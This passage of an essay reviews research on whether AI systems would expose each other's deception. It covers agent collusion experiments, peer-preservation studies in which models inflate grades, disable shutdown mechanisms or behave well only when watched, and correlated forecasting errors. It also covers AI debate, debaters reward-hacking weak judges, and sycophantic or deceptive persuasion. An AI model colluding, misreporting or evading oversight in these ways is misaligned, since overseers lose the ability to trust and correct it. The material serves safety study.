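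The treasure chest in Yudkowsky and Soares's city is an argument about *p*. If the plotters can take the reward away or destroy the informer, *p* is close to zero and no promised reward is large enough to make informing worthwhile. As the plotters gain power, *p* falls and *q* rises, and both changes weaken the case for informing. But punishing an informer after it has published its proof doesn't make the proof secret again, so a system might inform without protection if it cared enough about the outcome, though not if it wanted only the reward.

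Humans could also break their promise. A proposal from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, would give AGI systems basic legal rights, above all the right to make contracts, so that parties with conflicting goals can deal with each other without violence. An informer with that right could sue for its reward. This would raise *p*, but only while courts still have power over the other AI systems.

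AI systems that plot together also have trouble enforcing bargains, because no court will divide their gains. Ruthenis suggests that they could build a successor AI whose goals combine theirs, but concedes that each might try to sabotage it in its own favour during construction. This is a serious obstacle to a joint takeover but a much smaller one to joint silence. Although one defector can ruin a deception, staying silent doesn't require the plotters to divide anything yet or to act at the same moment, so they have less to agree on.

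A plot across several firms could also fail because one of the systems does not share its aims. For a system that even partly favours human interests, *V* may be zero or negative, in which case it would inform without a reward. Another comment on Ruthenis's essay predicts that partly aligned systems would form a natural coalition with humanity against the rest. The counterargument is that only systems able to notice the deception could report it, and an honest model a year behind the leaders may not notice it. If only three or four systems are capable enough, and their developers used similar methods, those systems could all have acquired the same unwelcome goals.

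### When each side would be right

Drexler is most likely to be right while humans can still restrict or shut down the deceiver, because the rewards and protection they offer other AI systems are then worth something. At least one AI system would also have to be able and willing to complete the exposure chain. Developers can improve the odds by training some systems separately and rewarding them for finding faults in the others. One such system might be enough to expose a hostile AI by acting once, although containing that AI might take a network of them working for as long as the danger lasts.

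Yudkowsky and Soares would be right if every system that could detect the deception had goals that humans would never willingly serve, and those systems could bargain with each other more reliably than with people. The systems could also stay silent without any bargain, as can happen when they all benefit from users continuing to use them.

Researchers can test whether current models report each other's faults, but more capable systems might behave differently. An AI system is most likely to expose another's deception during a period when some systems can detect it and none can yet shield the deceiver from human action. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and it would not exist at all if only a system strong enough to overpower humans could detect a sophisticated deception.

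## Tests of whether AI systems catch and report each other's faults

An AI system may fail to expose another's fault because it notices the fault but does not report it, or because it has the same fault and does not notice it. Researchers have tested both possibilities on tasks such as checking code, grading another agent's answers and forecasting events. None of these experiments involves a campaign to deceive the public.

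### Two agents that stop checking

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, had pairs of large language model (LLM) agents work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, both agents do a task, such as looking for a bug in a piece of code, and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of what the other did. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the complete log never arrives and they should always reject. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, report that pairs started accepting each other's work anyway in 93.6 per cent of runs across ten models.

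The scoring explains why agents break the rule. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the facts, whether or not the agent followed the rule. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, solves about 87 per cent of its tasks. An agent that blindly accepts its partner's work earns 8.7 points per verdict on average, while one that obeys the rule and rejects the work earns 1.3 and is repeatedly told that it was wrong. The agents also write private notes that they can read in later episodes. In 98 of 100 cases, a Qwen3.6 agent wrote a note relaxing the rule before it first accepted work without the log.

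More capable models were not reliably more careful. On ten task sequences, both agents accepted without the log in 14 per cent of episodes with Google's Gemma 4 31B, 85 per cent with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 82 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks.

Better work by the agents being checked can even make the checking worse. Suppose that a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting bad work costs an extra fine of λ. If a share *p* of the work is correct, Luo and colleagues show that blind acceptance pays whenever

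λ < (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

To make blind acceptance unprofitable, the fine must exceed about 11 points at *p* = 0.87 and 196 points at *p* = 0.99. The same problem could arise with a system that checks reassuring statements about AI. If nearly all the statements are true, the system can approve every one and still score almost perfectly, while missing the few false statements it was meant to catch.

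### After the reward stops

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether this habit survives once the reward for it is gone. The experiment used a shorter version of the game with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each pair played until both agents had accepted work without the log in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and restarted the game from that point under different conditions, using 15 histories for each model. The table shows how often both agents accepted unverified work in the episodes that followed.

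| Change after the habit has formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained fine of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same fine, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

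Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. The reward therefore starts the collusion, and the agents' memory of past dealings keeps it going. The fine was a weak deterrent because, if 87 per cent of the work is correct, it makes rejecting worth only 2.6 points more per verdict than accepting. Without an explanation, an agent would need many episodes to notice so small a difference.

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one. When the reward had stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but its partner still did so in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of verdicts for the three models. When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. If the new agent was another company's model, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. When two fresh agents of different models started together, it appeared that quickly in 38 of 90 runs.

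The result for mixed pairs counts against the exposure argument, which relies on rival companies' models to check each other independently. An explicit agreement came before the collusion in only 9 of the 45 histories, and in none of those with GPT-6-Luna. In the other 36, the agents colluded without one because each had learned from the same reward that a summary was good enough.

Cahyono's other tests suggest that the agents had little loyalty to each other. In one test on GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the answer was no. All 60 answers from colluding agents were truthful, even though these agents had accepted the work in 50 of their 60 verdicts. In another test, the partner said its work might be wrong and asked the agent to accept it as a favour. The colluding agents accepted wrong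 work in only 2 of 27 cases.

Colluding agents of all three models also checked work properly once they could receive complete logs. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, they accepted it in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases. They seem to have learned to accept summaries as evidence rather than to protect their partners. The auditor's test gives some reason to expect exposure, but the auditor knew what to ask. An agent that answers truthfully when questioned may never raise the matter itself, and someone investigating pacification might not know what to ask.

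The rates in the table may overstate how persistent such habits are, because Cahyono used only pairs that had started to collude within ten episodes. Collusion was less persistent in a small trial with database searches instead of code, where telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 episode in 25.

### Collusion over prices

*Algorithmic collusion by large language models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, cited by Cahyono) found that pricing agents built on language models collude, and that innocuous phrases in their instructions change how much they collude. Later work by Keppo and colleagues found that models of different sizes still collude with each other, and that adding sellers reduces collusion, though not steadily.

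Cahyono ran a pilot in which two GPT-6-Luna agents set prices for rival firms. The competitive price was $1.47 and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. In three of five markets both firms settled near the monopoly price, and in the other two they stayed above it. Replacing one firm with a fresh agent broke the pattern in most periods, but only because the newcomer charged even more. The pilot therefore couldn't show whether a newcomer restores competition.

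Tacit price-fixing resembles silence about a fault that all products share, but the incentives may differ. A high price earns the seller more on every sale, whereas an AI system may gain nothing from keeping quiet about a competitor's fault unless its training or its owner has given it a reason to.

### Protecting another AI from shutdown

In the experiments described so far, an agent lost at most a few points when another agent judged it badly. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested what models do when a bad verdict could get the other agent shut down. For example, a model might have to grade another AI agent's work for a company that shuts down any agent scoring below a threshold, and the true score is always below it. Nobody asks the model to protect the other agent, but it is given a history of good or bad past interactions with that agent. All eight models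 tested sometimes acted to save the other agent, and they did so more often when the history was good.

Score inflation is the finding most relevant to whether AI systems would expose each other, because a model assigned to check another's work reported on it falsely. The measure counts only the extra inflation when the policy mentions shutdown, which separates protection from ordinary leniency or poor marking. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes how Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Some models graded accurately when they believed people were watching but inflated scores otherwise.

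The figure of 99.7 per cent in Kahn's article is the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of an agent with which it had a good history. The rates of up to 99 per cent quoted in press coverage and summaries don't measure false grading either. Unlike the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do tasks that would lead to a shutdown, called them unethical and said that the other agent deserved an appeal. This is still disobedience, but it leaves the human overseer better informed than a false score would.

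The scenarios are artificial in ways that could affect the results. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the standard design. The model reads that it has played 47 rounds of trust games with the other agent and that their trust score is, for example, 9.5 out of 10. By default the other agent belongs to the same model family, so the standard test provides little evidence about whether one company's model would cover for a competitor's. The instructions also tell the model to keep working without asking for permission. The fictional employer is called OpenBrain, like the company in AI 2027, and a model trained on AI 2027 might take the name as a cue to play a scheming AI.

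Models can sometimes tell they are being tested. In a more realistic version with ordinary software tools, agents found in 16 instances that the file supposedly holding the other agent was almost all zeros. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result but recommend fully realistic settings for future work.

The wording of instructions has misled researchers before. According to Kahn, a Google DeepMind team found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when the instructions no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, told him that her team's instructions contained no such emphasis and that the team did not know why the models behaved as they did. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research centre behind the study, says that "peer-preservation"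 describes behaviour and makes no claim about intent.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 forum post, reports an independent replication with five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size was less consistent. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team also reran Gemini 3 Flash and got different figures from those it had published, possibly because Google had changed the model.

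The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human and the AI were not protected to significantly different degrees, which counts against the idea that AI systems favor other AI systems. A checker that hesitates to get anyone shut down or fired could still be bad at exposing faults, because a serious report usually has consequences for somebody.

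Withholding the consequences of a report from the checker is a partial remedy, since the inflation measured here appeared when the policy mentioned shutdown. But a capable model might infer the consequences, especially if the fault is serious. People can also read the reasoning that models write before they act. In the replication, almost all the misbehaving runs of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, included written reasoning that acknowledged the conflict with the instructions and justified going ahead. Others can check this evidence, provided that models keep writing down their reasons honestly.

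Training may make the problem harder to see without reducing it. The replication followed OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, through three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, but the model became less likely to copy the other agent to safety and more likely to behave well only when it appeared to be watched. This result comes from one small model, and larger models in the Qwen3.5 family tended to protect the other agent less.

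### Paying AI systems to report

Competition authorities have long rewarded cartel members for informing on the rest, usually by forgiving their fines. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI agents. The first agent to report a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape punishment and keep or improve its score. Later informers would get less, which gives every agent a reason to report quickly. The paper also suggests adding dedicated whistleblower agents that earn rewards for reporting.

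An AI agent is harder to reward or punish than a truck maker. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost, so a penalty on one version may not carry over to the next. It is also hard to establish which agent caused a pattern that emerged from several. Rewards could also encourage false reports, because an informer rewarded for every accusation has reason to make many. People may then stop listening, as they do to the watchdogs in Christiano's story.

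Rewarding evidence rather than accusations would reduce that risk, and Luo and colleagues have tried a version of this in training. Their method, PROVE, gives a model 1 point for a correct verdict based on the complete log and deducts 1 point for a wrong one. Without the log, rejecting the work earns nothing and accepting it loses a point, even if the work is correct. The agents still see the game's original scores, so they still have an incentive to accept work blindly.

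Qwen3.6-27B colluded in 65 per cent of episodes before training and in 1 per cent after fewer than 200 training games, with no detectable loss in the quality of its own work. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent for an untrained agent in the same position. When logs could be delivered, it accepted work after receiving the complete log about as often as before training, so it had not simply learned to reject everything.

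This supports Christiano's view that training can stop AI checkers from ignoring faults that trainers know how to score. But the reward depended on a simple mechanical test of whether the whole log had arrived, and nobody has an equivalent test for whether a statement such as "our systems are under control" is supported by enough evidence. The trained model also learned only to withhold approval, while exposing manipulation requires telling an outsider who hasn't asked, which no agent in these games had to do.

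### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An AI system that is willing to report another's faults will still miss them if both have the same blind spot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for shared errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were several generations old by late 2026. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. A model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77.

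A standard formula converts this into a number of independent forecasters. Suppose *k* forecasters have equally large errors with variance σ², and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Averaging *n* independent forecasters would give σ²/*n*, so the group is worth

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With three models and *r* = 0.77, *n* is about 1.2, and Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". Adding more models would barely help, because *n* cannot exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.3.

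### How much of the correlation is built in

The figure of 0.77 exaggerates how many blind spots the models share, because all forecasts of the same yes-or-no event are scored against the same outcome. Suppose two experts forecast fair coin tosses and both correctly say 50 per cent every time. Each expert's error is −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 1, so the formula counts them as one forecaster, even though a better expert could not have avoided those errors.

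Spiro's results allow a rough estimate of this effect. The Brier score is a forecaster's average squared error, and subtracting the square of the average error leaves the variance of the errors, *V*. For the three models *V* averages 0.16. Let *q* be the share of questions that ended in yes, so the outcomes themselves have variance *q*(1 − *q*). Assume that the models are equally good and well calibrated apart from a constant lean, meaning that the events to which they give 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time once that lean is removed. Assume also that their forecasts are unrelated among questions with the same outcome. The covariance of two models' errors is then *V*²/(*q*(1 − *q*)), and dividing by *V* gives a built-in correlation of

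*r*₀ = *V* / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

A forecaster who knows nothing has *V* = *q*(1 − *q*), so *r*₀ is 1, as with the coin. The table applies the formula to three possible values of *q*. The third column shows the correlation that would have to remain among questions with the same outcome for the total to reach 0.77, and the last column shows the *n* calculated from that remaining correlation.

| Questions ending in yes | Built-in correlation | Remaining correlation | Independent forecasters (*n*) |
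|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.00 | 3.0 |

On these assumptions, most of the measured correlation comes from the outcomes, and the three models could be worth about two to three independent ones. But the assumption that the models are well calibrated is doubtful. If their forecasts are further from the average than their knowledge justifies, the outcomes explain less of the correlation, and the models share more errors than the table suggests. A better test would measure the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no.

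Because the models might have seen some of the answers in training, Spiro also removed the 27 per cent of questions on which all three were nearly certain and right. The correlation on the remaining questions was 0.78. But removing those questions doesn't settle the coin-toss problem and may make it worse. On the questions that were left, GPT-4o and Gemini had Brier scores of 0.242 and 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50 per cent. Forecasters who know little, and so stay close to 50 per cent, will have strongly correlated errors even if they have never shared a source.

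The comparison with people has the same weakness. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but better forecasters have a lower built-in correlation. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.084. By the formula above, two otherwise independent forecasters with that score would have an error correlation of about 0.35 if 40 per cent of questions ended in yes. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both groups, and people about as accurate as the models.

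All three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is a more direct sign of common bias than the correlation, which leaves it out by subtracting each model's average error. Overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning could explain the overestimates, and so could a tendency to stay near 50 per cent on questions that more often end in no.

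People may share some of these biases. Human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release were most biased on largely the same topics as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. The correlation is tentative because it rests on five topics and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it holds, a person who checks an AI's answer against their own intuition may agree with it when both are wrong.

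For exposure, the chance that every checker misses the same deception matters more than the average error. If two models each miss it with probability *m*, and their misses have correlation *r*, the chance that both miss it is

*m*² + *r* *m*(1 − *m*).

If two AI models each miss a deception 30 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 15 per cent, and at 0.77 it rises to about 25 per cent, which is little better than using one model. Forecasts of world events can't show which correlation applies to spotting a deceptive AI. To find out, researchers could plant known deceptions in AI systems' reports and count how often models from different companies miss the same ones.

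## Experiments in which people hear two AI systems argue

An AI system that reports a rival's deception still has to convince people. It may do this better than a human critic, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Researchers have tested, mostly on science and health questions, whether a second AI that contradicts the first helps people find the truth.

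### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making statements to a human judge.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system wins.
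5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each tries only to win.

The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only needs to find one false part that the judge can check. If one system says a new model passed all its safety tests, the other can name a test it failed, and the judge only has to look up that result.

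Debate may not work for every question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving equations with choosing between two immigration policies, where a compelling lie may win. Whether AI is under control seems closer to the policy question, although some of the evidence consists of narrow claims a judge could check.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time, so the judge is like a user who relies on one assistant without knowing whether it is honest.

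Early results were mixed. Debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly help judges answer reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues reported better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where skilled human debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Debates between GPT-4 models in the same study did not help.

### Claims about COVID-19

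In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge read a claim, such as that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones, and said whether it was true. The judge then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which had sources to cite, and answered again. They ran 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

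| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was also not significant (*p* = 0.13), so the results don't establish that debate helps sceptics less. Each judge took part in several sessions, so the 448 sessions provide less information than 448 sessions with different judges would.

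The 60.0 per cent for consultancy is an average over truthful and misleading advisers, which had opposite effects. In the paper's breakdown of the sessions, a single adviser arguing for the truth raised judges' accuracy from about 62 to 84 per cent, and one arguing for a falsehood lowered it from about 61 to 37 per cent. Accuracy after a debate was 70 per cent. Judges who heard a debate were therefore about 33 points more accurate than those who heard only a misleading adviser, a much larger difference than the 10-point average advantage suggests, but about 14 points less accurate than those who heard only a truthful one.

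If a single adviser is right with probability *a*, the judge's expected accuracy is

84*a* + 37(1 − *a*) per cent,

which reaches 70 per cent when *a* is about 0.7. On these figures, debate beats a single adviser only if that adviser is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. AI assistants probably do better than that on everyday questions, so a second AI that always disagreed would usually make their users less accurate. It would be more like insurance, with a cost on ordinary days and a large benefit if the first system ever misled people about something important. The calculation assumes that people would trust a usually reliable adviser no more than these judges trusted theirs. They would probably trust it more, and its occasional deceptions would then do more damage.

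Debate also reduced misplaced confidence. The judges' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser. The consultancy score was worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent.

### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics on which most people have weaker opinions, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The experiment had 507 human participants, but they were split across five set-ups, and the detailed results cover 493 of them.

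| Set-up | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant. In that group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. The group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so guessing again could also have raised its score, but then about half of the 38 people who started out right would have ended up wrong. The debate therefore corrected people, although the final score of 53 out of 92 is not far above chance.

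The last two groups in the table saw the same kind of debate as the first group and answered again before any discussion. Combining all three gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 per cent. This 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of the effect than the 16 points in the first group alone, and closer to the 7 points that Rahman and colleagues found.

Participants who heard a single adviser became no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. This combination would help a deceiver, because people who feel sure have less reason to check.

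After the debate, one group answered a different question on the same subject. It scored 58.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues think the benefit of the debate carried over, because this group did about as well as the one that answered the original question. However, the margin of error runs from 49 to 67 per cent, so the benefit may not have carried over. This matters for pacification because a campaign of reassurance would consist of many claims, and someone who refutes one of them needs people to doubt the others as well.

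Groups might do better than individuals. Carro and colleagues put judges who had seen the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident judges. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, so the groups were still wrong about a third of the time. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Larger groups may not help much either, because people who have read the same misleading argument are likely to make the same mistake.

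### Debaters that exploit the judge

People who don't want to read a debate could ask another AI to judge it for them. Carro and colleagues tried this with several models that were weaker than the debaters. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (not a significant change), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of the other models changed little. The stronger judges could probably already answer many of the questions correctly, which left little room for improvement.

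Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate. GPT-4o, when told to answer as a person with a particular background and beliefs, was right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges. Part of the explanation may be how much the debaters know that the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A second AI that misses the same errors as the judge would therefore add little.

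A debater can also learn to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the model worked alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers also had the same model play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without it.

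This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, its objections kept getting longer and it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Their 150-word limit prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

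A company that rewarded its AI for persuading users that competitors were lying could run into the same problem. The AI might learn which accusations people find convincing, whether or not they are true. Human judges probably have weaknesses too, though different ones from the small model in this experiment.

Even a debate that ends in the right verdict can leave the judge with a misleading picture. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in many ways, and so can choose true statements that also serve some other purpose. They prove a version of this for a formal type of debate in which one system makes a long series of small numerical claims and the other can challenge any of them. The verifier rejects a challenged claim only if its error exceeds a small threshold, so the first system can shade every claim slightly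 in one direction and still win. Each shift conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Holland and colleagues suggest also checking for errors that lean the same way over many rounds. Their proof measures how much hidden information a transcript carries, and doesn't show that a human reader would come to believe anything false. Still, commercial rivals could create a similar problem. Two companies' systems could argue truthfully about which of them is safer and leave the audience with the impression that at least one is safe.

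### When nobody orders the AI systems to disagree

In both experiments with human judges, the researchers told the two systems to take opposite sides, and one of them always defended the truth. They also chose topics with known answers so that they could score the judges. Real rivals that collude or share a bias may not disagree.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) comes closer to this situation. In an online experiment, 348 people received advice from one, three or five AI advisers that had no orders to disagree. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They predicted better with three advisers than with one on the income and dating tasks, but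 five advisers were no better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers strongly affected participants' answers. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the answer most of the three advisers gave. It shows how often participants kept a right answer when the majority was wrong, and how often they gave up a wrong answer when the majority was right.

| Task | Kept right answer, all three advisers wrong | Kept right answer, one adviser dissented | Corrected wrong answer, all three advisers right | Corrected wrong answer, one adviser dissented |
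|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting adviser made people far more likely to keep a correct answer when the other advisers were wrong. This is good evidence for the exposure argument, since it suggests that one honest AI among several misleading ones could make a difference. But a mistaken dissenter also kept many people from accepting correct advice. When five advisers split three to two, people gained nothing from the advice. Some of these differences may come from the cases themselves, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisers agreed, and cases that all the advisers get wrong may be unusual.

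The 21 per cent in the first row suggests that asking several AI systems for reassurance can be risky. If they all make the same mistake, they may persuade a user who was right to worry that nothing is wrong, and the user may feel more certain for having checked.

The researchers also gave participants a second opinion and paid them to read it. An ordinary user would have to think of asking another assistant, and someone the first assistant has reassured has little reason to. Those who do ask are likely to be already suspicious.

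## Whether competing firms gain by telling users the truth

A second assistant that contradicts the first can help users only if some company finds it profitable to sell one. Critics of the exposure argument are partly right to doubt that any will. They argue that every AI company earns more from contented users and so has no reason to upset them. Companies do share a motive to flatter, but users seem to want only so much flattery, and a company's competitors don't share its wish to protect its reputation.

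### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

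El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The models produced this content even though they had been instructed to stay truthful.

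The two sales figures should not be paired because they come from the same model trained in different ways, and nor should the election figures, which come from different models. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model, not growth in sales or votes. The table gives matched figures for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Gain over untrained model (points) | Messages with false claims |
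|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims usually became more common, but most messages still contained none, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across all measures of harm, both models and both training methods. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them 520 times out of 925.

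The simulated customers saw only the two pitches and could not look up the true product description. Neither seller could point out a lie in the other's pitch. The experiment therefore shows how competition affects honesty when nobody can expose a lie. If a rival could have published the true description, different pitches might have won.

### What users reward

Real users also reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more than humans did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

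They also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. People who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

OpenAI acted on this kind of approval in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour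 was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because a small group of users who tried it had liked it.

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

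The episode shows that user approval can push a company towards flattery, but users object when the flattery becomes obvious. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes concern among users, AI experts and former executives. Competing products can also help users notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025, in which some users reported that Claude or Gemini criticised the same prompts that ChatGPT had praised. Users would find it much harder to notice a smaller change that every company made gradually.

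### How flattering advice can still help

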